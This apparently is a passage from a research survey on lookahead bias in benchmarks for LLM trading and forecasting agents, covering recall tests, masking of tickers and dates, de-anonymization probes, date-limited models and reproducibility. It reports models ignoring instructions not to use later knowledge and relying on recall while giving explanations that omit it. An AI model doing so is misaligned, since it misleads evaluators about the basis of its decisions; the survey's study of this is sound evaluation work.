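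Gao and colleagues repeated the test on data from 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The recall scores fell almost to zero, as they should if they measure memory, and b₃ was no longer significant. That loss of significance adds little, because b₃ is hard to estimate when the scores barely vary. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so some of the model's skill was real.

A negative result doesn't rule out a leak. The recall score depends on the model answering "up" or "down", and Qian and colleagues showed that a model can deny knowing a fact and still get it right. If GPT-5 did that here, its recall scores would be low and the test could miss the leak. Too little data could also hide an effect.

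### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev test whether a model can ignore what it knows by comparing its forecasts from two prompts. Both prompts contain the same figures, such as an interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. Both tell the model not to use knowledge from after May 2002 and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. One says that today is 15 May 2005, when these were the actual US figures, and the other says that it is 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same.

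The test statistically compared 100 forecasts from each of the two prompts, and repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. It did the same for inflation and growth. All three models tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three measures.

The largest differences were around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the true date of November 2008, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts than when the date was given as 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often sounded like ordinary economic reasoning and didn't mention the crisis. Only the comparison with the 2030 forecasts gave reason to suspect that it was relying on recall.

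Failing this test is a strong sign that the model didn't follow the instruction, but not that it used information from after the forecast date. The forbidden period includes the three years before that date, so a model could fail by using what it knows about 2006 to 2008 and nothing later. It might also react to the year 2030 itself, perhaps because of science fiction. Eliseev and Seleznev tried other future dates and mostly found much smaller differences, so such a reaction probably isn't the main cause of failure. Passing proves little, because a model could use forbidden knowledge with both dates and arrive at the same forecasts.

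A second version of the test moves the limit up to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. The models failed this too, but possibly for a different reason. With the true date of May 2021, they knew about the pandemic, as any forecaster at the time would have. Eliseev and Seleznev call this "context bias". It can make a backtest misleading even though it isn't lookahead, because the model won't have the same background knowledge when it forecasts the real future. At least one response did contain lookahead, because Qwen3 referred to the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation from August 2008.

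Jia (2026) points out in *HindsightBench* that a model can benefit from hindsight without remembering the exact outcome, since knowing what the period was like can be enough. The audit compares a model's decisions when the prompt shows the real date, gives only the date, masks the date or replaces it with another historical one. These tests can reveal hindsight but not remove it, so evaluators either mask the identifying details or use only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

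## How does masking names and dates block recall?

A model can recall what a stock did next only if it can identify the stock and the date. Masking removes those clues from the data, because telling a model to forget the outcome is unreliable. A label such as `asset_0042` replaces the company's name and a day number replaces the date, but the agent still sees how far the price rose or fell.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents KTD-FIN, a trading benchmark built around masking. An agent starts with a simulated one million yuan and trades the stocks in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. It sees prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Limiting the data this way makes recall easier to spot, because an agent that writes about a company's brand can't have learned about it from the data.

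### The masking algorithm

Market data reaches the agent through both the prompt and its tools, so masking has to cover both. If one tool returned a real ticker symbol (the short code for a stock), the agent would know which company was behind that alias for the rest of the run. The harness therefore sits between the agent and the data and translates in both directions:

1. At the start of an episode, which is one run through a test period, the harness creates an alias map. The map pairs every ticker with an alias and every date with a day number.
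2. The harness uses the aliases throughout the prompt, including in the list of the agent's own holdings.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the harness translates the aliases in the call back into real tickers and queries the market data.
4. It masks the tickers and dates in the result before the agent sees it.
5. When the agent submits orders, the harness translates the aliases again and trades the real stocks.

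The aliases stay the same within an episode so the agent can keep track of what it owns. The harness shuffles them between episodes. If `asset_0042` were always the same company, anything an agent or its developer learned about it in one episode would help identify it in the next.

Suppose an episode starts on 3 March 2025, and the map pairs an invented stock, SH609999, with `asset_0042`. On 12 March, which is day 9, the agent asks for a snapshot of `asset_0042`. The harness looks up SH609999 and fetches its data up to 11 March, since the tools show no market data from the current day. The stock rose 12.4% in the 20 trading days to 11 March. The harness masks the ticker and the date, so the agent reads that `asset_0042` rose 12.4% in the 20 trading days to day 8. If the agent decides to buy `asset_0042`, the harness buys SH609999.

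The 12.4% doesn't change, because the harness calculates every figure from the original prices. Some other clues remain. The agent knows that it is trading the CSI300, and it can see which board (section of the stock exchange) each stock belongs to, because the boards have different limits on daily price moves. The day numbers can also hint at the day of the week. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the latest data available on day 0 is from day −3, which suggests that day 0 is a Monday.

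### What the agent sees under each condition

KTD-FIN can mask names and dates separately, to show which of them triggers recall. The invented record above would look like this under each condition:

| Condition | Stock | Latest data | 20-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | SH609999 | 11 March 2025 | +12.4% |
| Names masked | `asset_0042` | 11 March 2025 | +12.4% |
| Dates masked | SH609999 | Day 8 | +12.4% |
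| Both masked | `asset_0042` | Day 8 | +12.4% |

Agents must give a reason for every order, and Zhu and colleagues quote 14 that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave under the four conditions. With nothing masked, it bought Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power as a defensive utility. With only the dates masked, it still mentioned one company's place in the rare-earth sector. When the names were masked, brands and industries disappeared from its reasons, though it still called one stock's valuation "reasonable" without any valuation data. With both masked, it cited only figures such as returns, volatility and its own losses.

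The names therefore seem to trigger more recall than the dates. One of the quotes is weaker evidence of recall than Zhu and colleagues suggest. With nothing masked, the model mentioned that a chipmaker's shares had jumped on 18 October. They say the date couldn't have come from the price data, but one of the benchmark's tools returns daily prices, so the model may have read it there.

A few quotes also can't show how common such reasons were. The experiments on instructed ignorance found that a model can use recalled information without mentioning it, so a model that cites only figures may still have relied on recall.

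### Did masking change the trading?

Zhu and colleagues also varied how much information the agent had. In the "memory-only" mode, it got a list of stocks and the state of its account, but no prices and no tools. In a second mode, it also got a fixed set of price data, and in a third, it could use six research tools. The table shows Step-3.5-Flash's median returns over test periods of about 43 trading days.

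| Information | Nothing masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| List of stocks only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Fixed table of price data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The 0.00% in the first row means that the agent kept all its money in cash. Zhu and colleagues report that it declined to trade in all 25 cells (runs with different combinations of settings) once the tickers were hidden. They say in the introduction that the agent had the same price figures in those cells as before, but in the results section they link the missing trades to the memory-only mode, which has no price figures. The second account is more plausible because the masked agent did trade when it had data.

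An agent with only a list of meaningless labels has no reason to buy anything, so holding cash was the sensible choice. The result shows that the unmasked agent's trades in this mode came from its associations with the names, which masking removed. It doesn't show how much an agent relies on memory when it also has price data.

Trading on names alone didn't make money either. Step-3.5-Flash had a median loss of 0.16%, even though its training data may have covered most of the test periods. The reasons it gave suggest that it was recalling the companies' reputations rather than which stocks went up.

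The masked agent did 0.28 percentage points better than the unmasked one with research tools, but 0.15 points worse with the fixed table. The CSI300 moved between −6.5% and +24.3% during the test periods, so differences this small could easily be chance. They give no sign that real names helped this model make money.

Similar returns with and without masking also don't mean that the model remembered nothing useful. It may have gained by recalling some winners and lost as much by buying other companies for their reputations. Masking may also have changed the agent's decisions, since two quite different portfolios can earn the same amount.

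Three other models, all using the research tools, did earn less when masked:

| Model | Nothing masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% |

These drops of 1.0 to 1.3 points are what we would expect if memory had been helping. But Claude Opus 4.7 also traded much more when masked. At an annual rate, it bought and sold 73.5 times the value of its portfolio, compared with 21.4 times when unmasked. The benchmark charges 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, or about 0.10% on average, so the extra cost over 43 of the year's 252 trading days is roughly:

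(73.5 − 21.4) × 43/252 × 0.10% ≈ 0.9%

That is most of Claude's 1.04-point drop. The other two models traded only slightly more when masked, so trading costs can't explain their results.

Wang's benchmark runs each period of the US market twice, once with real names and once masked. The difference between the two runs is meant to show how much the identities change the model's behaviour, but it can't show why. A model may invest more when it sees real names because it remembers a rally, or because it is more willing to buy companies it recognises.

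Even a perfect mask wouldn't separate skill from market exposure, which accounted for most of the return in Wang's typical run. Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates masked. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with an average return of 70.3% across its runs. Of that, 41.8 points came from general market movement and 29.2 from broad styles, while stock picking reduced the return by 0.7 points. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock picking, by 0.2 points.

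### Can a model see through the mask?

A model might still recognise a stock from its price pattern. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran a de-anonymization probe, in which models try to recover the real names and dates from masked material. They prepared 200 cases, each a stock on one date, and saved the masked tool results that an agent would see. The ten models from the trading test acted as attackers. For each case, an attacker named up to five possible tickers and guessed the date, industry and board.

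| What the attacker had to get right | Best attacker | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The stock, in one guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| The stock, in five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| The date, within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| The stock in five guesses and the date | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at finding the stock in five guesses, GLM-5.1 at guessing the date, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at getting both. The attackers nearly always got the board right because it wasn't masked, which confirms that they could read the material.

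The last row matters most because recalling what a particular stock did next requires both the stock and the date. Gemini's 1.5% is only 3 of 200 cases. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mask effectively stops the model from using its memory of the stocks.

Masking names and dates doesn't completely block recall. The best attackers identified either the stock or the date on its own about seven or eight times as often as random guessing would. Recognising the date alone can be enough to make money. The CSI300 rose 24.3% in one test period, in autumn 2024, so an agent that recognised the period could have profited by buying almost anything. A vague sense of familiarity might also influence an agent that can't name the stock.

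However, the comparison with chance probably overstates how well the attackers recognised stocks. The random guesser picks from all 300 stocks, but the attackers could see which board a stock was on and rule out stocks on other boards. If a board had only 25 stocks in the index, five random guesses from that board would include the right one 20% of the time. Some of the 10.2% may come from narrowing down the list rather than remembering prices.

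### Masking the news

The harness can mask a table of prices by replacing the values in the ticker and date columns. News stories are harder to mask because a product, a chief executive or a well-known event can identify the company as easily as its name.

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) describes an early attempt at masking text. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, with and without the company's name. Their program replaced full and partial matches of the official name with "Blahblahblah", so it masked "Costco" as well as "Costco Wholesale Corporation". It also replaced up to 20 of each company's products and services, which it looked up in the Google Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

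Their examples show that masking can leave clues to a company's identity. In a headline about a delay to the video game *Halo Infinite*, the program replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the game, which Microsoft publishes. The program also masked only the company the question was about. When the question was about the chipmaker AMD, a headline on its merger talks with another chipmaker, Xilinx, still named Xilinx, so a model that remembered the merger could easily work out the missing name.

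BlindTrade, a trading system for US stocks described in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026), replaces more identifiers. It turns Apple's ticker, AAPL, into `STOCK_0026` and uses the Google Knowledge Graph to replace names such as "Apple", "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in the news. Four agents then score the stocks from different angles, such as price trends or news, and other software combines the scores into a portfolio. The prompts still contain the real date, along with an instruction not to use later information, so BlindTrade corresponds to the KTD-FIN condition that masks only names.

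Jeon and Lee claim only to have stopped a model from seeing a ticker and buying the stock because it's Apple. They didn't compare masked and unmasked runs, so they can't say how much masking reduced recall. When they shuffled the system's predictions among the stocks, the correlation between predictions and returns fell from an already weak 0.015 to 0.0004. They take this as evidence that the predictions contained a legitimate signal, but shuffling would also break predictions based on memory, so the test can't distinguish analysis from recall.

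Wang's benchmark also removes dates and years from headlines and rescales each stock's price to start at 100. It must also rescale per-share amounts in the headlines by the same factor. If a stock starts at $80 and a headline later gives a price target of $120, the agent reads a target of 150. It can still compare the target with the current price, but it can't use the dollar amount to identify the company.

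### Entity neutering

All these methods rely on a program knowing in advance which words give the company away. "Entity neutering", a method developed by Engelberg and co-authors, instead has one language model mask the text and another try to identify the company. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, describe the steps as they applied them to transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors:

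1. A model replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders.
2. A separate model call tries to name the company and the date from the masked text. If it gets neither, the text is finished.
3. If it gets either one, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable phrases.
4. The second model tries again. If it still succeeds, the process starts over with instructions to mask more aggressively, for up to three rounds.

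A guess at the name counts as correct if its similarity to the real name is at least 75 out of 100, and a guess at the date counts as correct if it is within seven days of the real date. The first masked version of a passage from an Apple earnings call failed the test. The paraphrase changed "Please note" to "Please be aware" and called the Securities and Exchange Commission "the regulatory body". The wording matters because a model may recognise a company from phrases its executives repeat every quarter, even when all the names are removed.

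Wu and colleagues compared neutering to a standard program that replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly small model, then tried to identify the transcripts.

| Method | Company identified | Date identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement | 66.88% | 6.03% |
| Entity neutering | 9.04% | 2.81% |

Simple replacement changed nearly a fifth of the text but failed to hide two thirds of the companies. What a company sells and how its executives talk about it were often enough to identify the company.

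Neutering appears to work even better on news. In a talk abstract, Mullins, one of the method's developers, reports a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. Earnings calls are probably harder to neuter because they are long, averaging about 9,500 tokens (words or parts of words) in Wu and colleagues' sample, so they contain more clues. The three-round limit also lets through some transcripts that failed the last test.

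Mullins reports that, for articles whose company the models couldn't identify, they judged the tone of the original and neutered versions the same way more than 90% of the time. The two sets of judgements predicted share prices about equally well. He treats the remaining difference as an upper limit on how much lookahead had helped with the original articles.

That is only an upper limit if the company's name can't also make the predictions worse, and Glasserman and Lin found that it can. For headlines from within GPT-3.5's training period, trading on the masked versions earned more than trading on the originals. They call this a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with how the model interprets the headline. For example, a model might treat the announcement of a date for Google's 2019 results as good news because it learned in training that Google did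 well that year. If distraction lowers an agent's score by 3 points and lookahead raises it by 2, the masked version will score 1 point higher, and a researcher who looked only at the difference would conclude that there was no lookahead.

Wu and colleagues instead object that masking also removes information the model could legitimately have used, so the model does worse with masking even when there is no lookahead.

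## When does masking fail, what does it cost, and what are the alternatives?

Masking can leave in enough detail for the model to recognise the case, or remove so much that the agent can no longer do the job well. Avoiding both is hard because the details that identify a company are often the ones an analyst needs to judge it.

### How models recognise masked cases

A single figure can be enough to identify a masked company. Very few stocks have ever jumped as much in a day as Kodak did after its 2020 loan announcement, and replacing the name and rescaling the price would leave that jump in the table. A neutral description of the event wouldn't hide much either, because a model that has memorized the story could identify Kodak from the size of the loan, which Gao and colleagues give as $765 million.

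More often, several ordinary clues together identify the company. Suppose an index has 300 companies, and a masked report contains three unrelated facts that each fit one company in ten. The first fact leaves about 30 candidates, the second leaves about 3, and the third usually leaves only the correct one.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured how often models could identify the company in masked news about S&P 500 companies. Their program removed names, ticker symbols, people, dates and price moves, but kept revenue, earnings and company forecasts, because those figures are the news. They showed each model 400 masked cases, with four possible companies of similar size from the same sector for each case. The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases. A guess based only on how much news each candidate was getting would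 have been right in 28%. Laya, a smaller model that anyone can download, was right in 32%.

If we assume a model guesses correctly at the 28% rate whenever it doesn't recognise the company, the commercial models recognised roughly half to two thirds of the cases. Picking from four names is much easier than naming a company outright, so these rates can't be compared directly with the low rates from KTD-FIN's price data.

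A model can also recognise a company without remembering what its shares did. The best recogniser, d1-ultra, ranked stocks about equally well with masked news (a correlation of 0.026 with the day's returns) and with real names (0.029). It may not have been using memory, or the names may have added little to what it had already worked out. Dehkordi and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but say that none of their evidence directly tests for memorised returns.

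### What a probe on single cases misses

Zhu and colleagues tested KTD-FIN's mask on one stock and one date at a time. This kind of test can catch a distinctive price path, a famous event or a set of linked clues within a single case, but not clues that build up over a run.

KTD-FIN keeps its aliases fixed within an episode, and its longest episode covers 548 trading days, so an agent that keeps notes could learn about `asset_0042` for more than two years. The sequential day numbers are an even bigger weakness, because an agent that recognises one date can work out all the others. The longest episode includes at least one very distinctive period, the CSI300's sharp rise in autumn 2024.

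A better probe would give the attacker everything the agent had seen by the last day, including its own notes.

### Hindsight that doesn't depend on names

A model trained on text up to 2026 has learned which kinds of company did well in the years before. Given a masked description from 2019 of a company that designs chips for training AI models, it can rank that company above a chain of department stores without seeing the name. The evaluator could hide the industry as well, but then the agent would have much less to analyse.

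Even price data alone leaves some room for this kind of hindsight. In KTD-FIN's long test, the language-model agents tended to pick volatile shares that had recently risen, while conventional statistical models trained on data up to 2022 tended to pick less volatile ones. Exposure to investment styles like these added between 12 and 29 percentage points to the agents' returns. Zhu and colleagues don't attribute the preference to hindsight, and the agents may just tend to pick rising shares. But a model that had learned which styles did well in 2024 and 2025 could make the same choices even with the names hidden.

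Masking also can't correct a list of companies chosen with hindsight. Suppose an investor could have bought ten companies in 2015. Eight gained 50% each and two went bankrupt, so the average return was 20%. A benchmark built today from companies that still exist would include only the eight, and an agent choosing among them at random would earn 50%, whether or not it saw their names. This is survivorship bias, and Wang's list of stocks has the same problem.

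The remedy is to use the list as it stood at the time. Dehkordi and colleagues include a stock only on days when it belonged to the S&P 500. The correction can change the result. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, cite FINSABER, a 20-year backtest in which language-model trading strategies stopped outperforming once its builders corrected for survivorship and lookahead bias.

### How much useful information masking removes

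Wu and colleagues use layoffs to show how masking can remove useful information. Investors may see a struggling retailer's announcement that it will cut 10,000 jobs as a sign of deeper trouble, but see the same announcement from a very profitable technology company as good cost control. If a program masks both the company's name and the number, the two announcements become the same sentence.

To measure the loss, they collected 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The model used each transcript to estimate the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. It worked from the original text, a version in which a standard program had replaced names, dates and numbers, and a version that had gone through entity neutering. The model couldn't have remembered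 the outcomes, so if masking made the estimates worse, it must have removed information that the model could legitimately use.

The researchers also ran the standard program while leaving one type of detail in place. The table shows how many percentage points the real chance of a downgrade rose when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher. A bigger number means a more useful estimate.

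| Version of the transcript | Rise in the chance of a downgrade |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points |
| Entity neutering | 4.9 points |
| Standard replacement | 4.7 points |
| Standard replacement, numbers and dates kept | 5.8 points |
| Standard replacement, companies and people kept | 5.8 points |
| Standard replacement, places kept | 4.9 points |

Masking removed about a fifth of the signal. When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked estimates into the same equation, the masked estimates added nothing detectable. Keeping either the figures or the names restored most of the lost signal, but these are also the best clues to a company's identity.

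They then asked the model to score ten separate credit risks and quote its evidence for each. Masking reduced the number of reasons it gave by only about 4%, but it often quoted different passages. For a company's competitive position, only about a third of the original quotes remained. Even when the model quoted the same passage, it tended to rate it as riskier. Wu and colleagues attribute about three fifths of the total loss to the model interpreting the same passages differently, and the rest to missing or different evidence.

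The loss depends on the task and isn't always a fifth. Masking weakened the relationship between the model's judgement of a call's tone and the share price's reaction by only about 6%. The loss for news headlines was also modest. The one-fifth figure may also be a poor guide to what a trading agent loses, since none of these tests involved an agent making a series of decisions.

Wu and colleagues also tested for lookahead by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. If memory was helping, the original transcripts should have given better predictions for that year's calls than for later ones. They didn't, even when the researchers shortened the forecast to three months so that more of the outcomes fell before the cutoff. So on this task, masking had a clear drawback and no visible benefit.

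That result may not carry over to other tests. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and Crane and colleagues found with economic figures that a model knows least about the year before its cutoff. The same check gave no usable result for share prices. Predictions were significantly worse before the cutoff, which neither memory nor its absence would explain, so Wu and colleagues set that result aside.

A benchmark builder can look for cases that masking has damaged without knowing any outcomes. Wu and colleagues compare the model's scores for the original and masked versions of a document, adjust for the general weakening that masking causes, and call the remaining difference the "anonymization gap". When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the masked score's predictive effect was 37% weaker with standard replacement and 24% weaker with neutering. For events before the cutoff, a large gap is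 ambiguous, because the model may have remembered the outcome when it scored the original.

### Remembering an outcome and believing in a company

An analyst in 2018 would have had an opinion of NVIDIA before opening a report about it, and could legitimately have used that opinion, but could not have known the company's 2019 share price. Masking is meant to stop an agent from using either its opinion of a company or its knowledge of later prices. This makes the test less realistic, because an agent in real use sees the companies' names and acts partly on its opinions of them. Its real performance could be better than its masked score, or worse if its opinions are bad.

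Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove a model's memory of past outcomes while keeping its general beliefs. Their method, FinCAD, first asks the model which way a stock went after each of 12 past dates, without giving it any market data. If the model is very sure about some dates and unsure about others, FinCAD treats its confidence as memory of particular outcomes. If the model is about equally sure on every date, FinCAD treats its confidence as a general belief and mostly leaves it alone.

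A steady belief can also be hindsight. A model that predicts with high confidence, on every date from 2006 to 2015, that NVIDIA will rise has probably learned this from the company's later success. Few people were that confident in 2006. A belief, however steady, is fair in a backtest only if someone could have held it on the date in question.

Beliefs can also be out of date. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, asked Google's Gemma to pick airline shares. The fortunes of Southwest and United had reversed since the mid-2010s, but the model's picks still reflected their old reputations. The researchers treated this as a bias and reduced it. But an agent in use today might have the same weakness, and a test that removes it no longer measures that agent.

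### Testing after the cutoff

The simplest alternative to masking is to keep real names and test only on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, as the fund investment benchmark DeepFund does (*Time Travel Is Cheating*, 2025). The agent keeps all the information it would have in real use, and the test doesn't rely on a mask to prevent recall.

The drawback is still that few such events exist, especially when several models must be tested on the same ones. Only one of KTD-FIN's ten short test periods came entirely after the cutoff of the model that Zhu and colleagues studied most closely.

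Short periods also make skill hard to distinguish from luck. Roy and colleagues had 277 trading days of data and calculated that they would need about 862 to reliably detect the effect they had observed. That is nearly three and a half years of trading, and by then several newer models will have replaced the one being tested.

Performance can also fall between two periods when the model remembers neither, so researchers have to be careful about treating a drop after the cutoff as evidence of memory. Dehkordi and colleagues included a language model with a stated cutoff of April 2024. The correlation between its forecasts and returns was 0.052 in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.001 in the first seven months of 2026. The model couldn't have remembered either period, since both came after its cutoff. The market may have changed, or the earlier result may have been partly luck.

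Live forecasting collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. LiveMacroEval, presented in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), asks for forecasts of economic figures before their official release. FutureX does the same for agents answering questions from 25 fields. The method works without knowing a model's cutoff, which developers may report wrongly or not at all. However, evaluators must wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts. A live test also covers only the conditions that occur while it runs, so a trading agent may finish the test without facing a crash.

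### Training models that stop at a date

Researchers can also train a new model only on text from before the test period, which gives them decades of usable history. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

These models are much weaker than ordinary ones. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares an instruction-tuned ChronoGPT with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small Alibaba model trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge rated ChronoGPT's answers better only 13% to 17% of the time.

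To check for leaks, the researchers asked each version to continue a list of US presidents. No version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leaks, because some versions also missed presidents they should have known. For example, the 2016 version didn't name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a date limit reduces performance very little. Some of the test results support this, but on a set of easy science questions their model scored 54.4% and Gemma scored 81.8%.

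Both models are far smaller than those that run today's agents, so they are unlikely to complete a long task with tools. They are more useful for checking a result. If a trading signal also appears when a date-limited model is given the news, memory can't fully explain it.

### Correcting what the model says

Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, so some researchers instead try to subtract the memory from an existing model's output. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. FinCAD computes two sets of scores, one with the financial data in the prompt and one from a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. It combines them as follows:

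corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

α sets the strength of the correction and depends on the company and the date. Suppose the data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which means a 73% chance of "buy", while memory alone gives scores of 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, the corrected score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for "sell", so the preference for buying disappears.

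Li and colleagues tested FinCAD on five models and five very large companies. For the model it affected most, average returns on 2010–2020 data fell by 67%. Results for 2025, which the models couldn't have memorized, barely changed for the three larger models. We would expect this pattern if FinCAD removes the effect of memory. But the companies are well known for their success, so FinCAD may also have removed a general bias in favor of them.

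The researchers also ranked eleven models by their results in each period. The correction raised the rank correlation between the two periods from 0.779 to 0.846. The uncorrected ranking already predicted the 2025 ranking fairly well, which suggests that memory inflated the scores more than it changed the order.

Merchant and Levy's method uses two small helper models, one trained on what the large model should forget and the other on what it should keep. The difference between the helpers' scores shifts the large model's output. This takes little compute, but it goes wrong if the helpers' answer format differs from the large model's. Both methods also need the large model's scores for every possible word, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide.

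Roy and colleagues tried to discard remembered forecasts instead of correcting them. They used membership inference, which estimates whether a piece of text was in a model's training data. The first version of their paper reported a 49% improvement in trading performance. After reviewers' comments, they found that they had charged trading costs to the other strategies but not to their own, and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. Once they fixed these errors and one other, no filter beat the unfiltered forecasts, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter. The memory scores had mostly reflected differences between the models rather than what each one remembered.

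### Inventing a world

The last option is to test the agent in a simulated world, which has no real history for it to recall. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude-based coding agent measurements from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. For example, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent had to work out the law from the data.

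The agent recovered the altered gravity in four of five runs, but familiar physics could still mislead it. In one run, it had to find how air resistance depends on speed. Its analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported the textbook power of 1 because that was simpler. Chauhan describes the benchmark as "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof". The study had attempted only 23 of its 60 planned runs, including just two with unaltered laws, so it can't show how often familiar knowledge misleads the agent.

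Invented worlds can also contain design mistakes. In another of Chauhan's worlds, agents kept finding a simple rule that the design was supposed to rule out. The builder of an invented stock market would also have to decide how prices react to news, so an agent that does well there has shown only that it can trade under the builder's assumptions.

| Method | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
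| Masking | Loses useful names and figures | The model recognises the case or uses general hindsight |
| Events after the cutoff | Little data, and a new test period for new models | The stated cutoff is wrong, or luck decides the result |
| Live forecasting | Waiting for outcomes | The test period contains no crash or other rare event |
| Date-limited models | Training a new model, which is weaker | Misdated training text; results may not apply to stronger models |
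| Corrected output | Extra computing and access to the model's scores | Removes fair beliefs or leaves hindsight in place |
| Invented worlds | Building and checking a simulator | Familiar patterns mislead the agent, or the world is unrealistic |

### Is the bias large enough to matter?

Researchers disagree about whether lookahead bias is serious enough to justify these drawbacks. When He and colleagues introduced ChronoBERT, they found that it predicted share prices from news about as well as Meta's much larger Llama 3.1, and concluded that the bias is modest in this setting. Wu and colleagues found that masking did more harm than the bias it was meant to remove. Ludwig and co-authors, however, argue that researchers can use a language model for prediction only if its training data excludes the evaluation sample. Dehkordi and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose enough for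 anyone to check this. For most models, this condition therefore rules out testing on events from before the training cutoff.

The strict position is compatible with the other two results because it is about what a researcher can prove, while they are about how large the bias was in particular cases. The size of the bias also seems to depend on how directly the test lets a model use its memory.

Two papers by He and colleagues illustrate this using the same financial newswire. In the first, the language model only turned headlines into numbers, and a separate equation fitted to earlier months made the forecasts. Date-limited and ordinary models did about equally well. In the second, He and colleagues prompted the models directly. The date-limited model's trades had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 0.95, while an ordinary model's had 1.76. They conclude that at least 54% of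 the apparent skill survives without leakage. The rest could be memory, but the ordinary models also trained on far more text, so they may interpret the news better.

Some outcomes are also easier for a model to recall than others. Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B for memory on two tasks. When the model's recall score was one standard deviation higher, its headline ratings predicted the next day's returns about 32% more strongly. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, the increase was only 12%. This may be because newspapers write about share prices every day and about a company's quarterly spending on equipment far less often.

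The models in the reassuring studies are also old or small by today's standards. The more recent GPT-5.6 Luna did very well in Wang's quiz on past share prices. An agent that uses a model like this to trade well-known shares under their real names has far more to recall, and many more chances to use it, than GPT-4o-mini had when it estimated the risk of a downgrade. The small bias found with GPT-4o-mini is therefore no reason to expect a small bias in such an agent.

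Evaluators can estimate the bias for their own task by running the masked and unmasked versions on events from before and after the cutoff. Suppose the unmasked agent beats the masked one by 10 points on the earlier events and by 4 points on the later ones. The model can't remember the later events, so the 4 points are roughly how much masking itself lowers the score. The other 6 are an estimate of what memory added, provided that masking lowers the score by about the same amount in both periods and that the model recognised few of the masked cases.

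## What must be saved so that a result can be regenerated?

Other people can check an estimate like this only if they know exactly what each agent saw and did, and published results often leave that out. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. One score came from the benchmark's official scaffold and the other from a custom one. The official scaffold's version label had since moved, so the version was hard to establish, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

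People use "reproducible" for three different things, and a benchmark can support one without the others. Re-scoring means grading the saved outputs again. Replay means stepping through the recorded calls again, running the scaffold's code but taking the model's answers from the record. A rerun means running the agent again from scratch.

### Re-scoring

To re-score a run, an evaluator needs whatever the grader examined, such as the patch from a repair task or the final state of a booking database, plus the grader itself and any hidden tests. Re-scoring usually takes little compute because the agent doesn't run again. It can correct errors caused by a faulty grader, as Liu did with the ungraded airline conversations. It can also confirm that the score follows from the output, but not whether the agent copied the answer.

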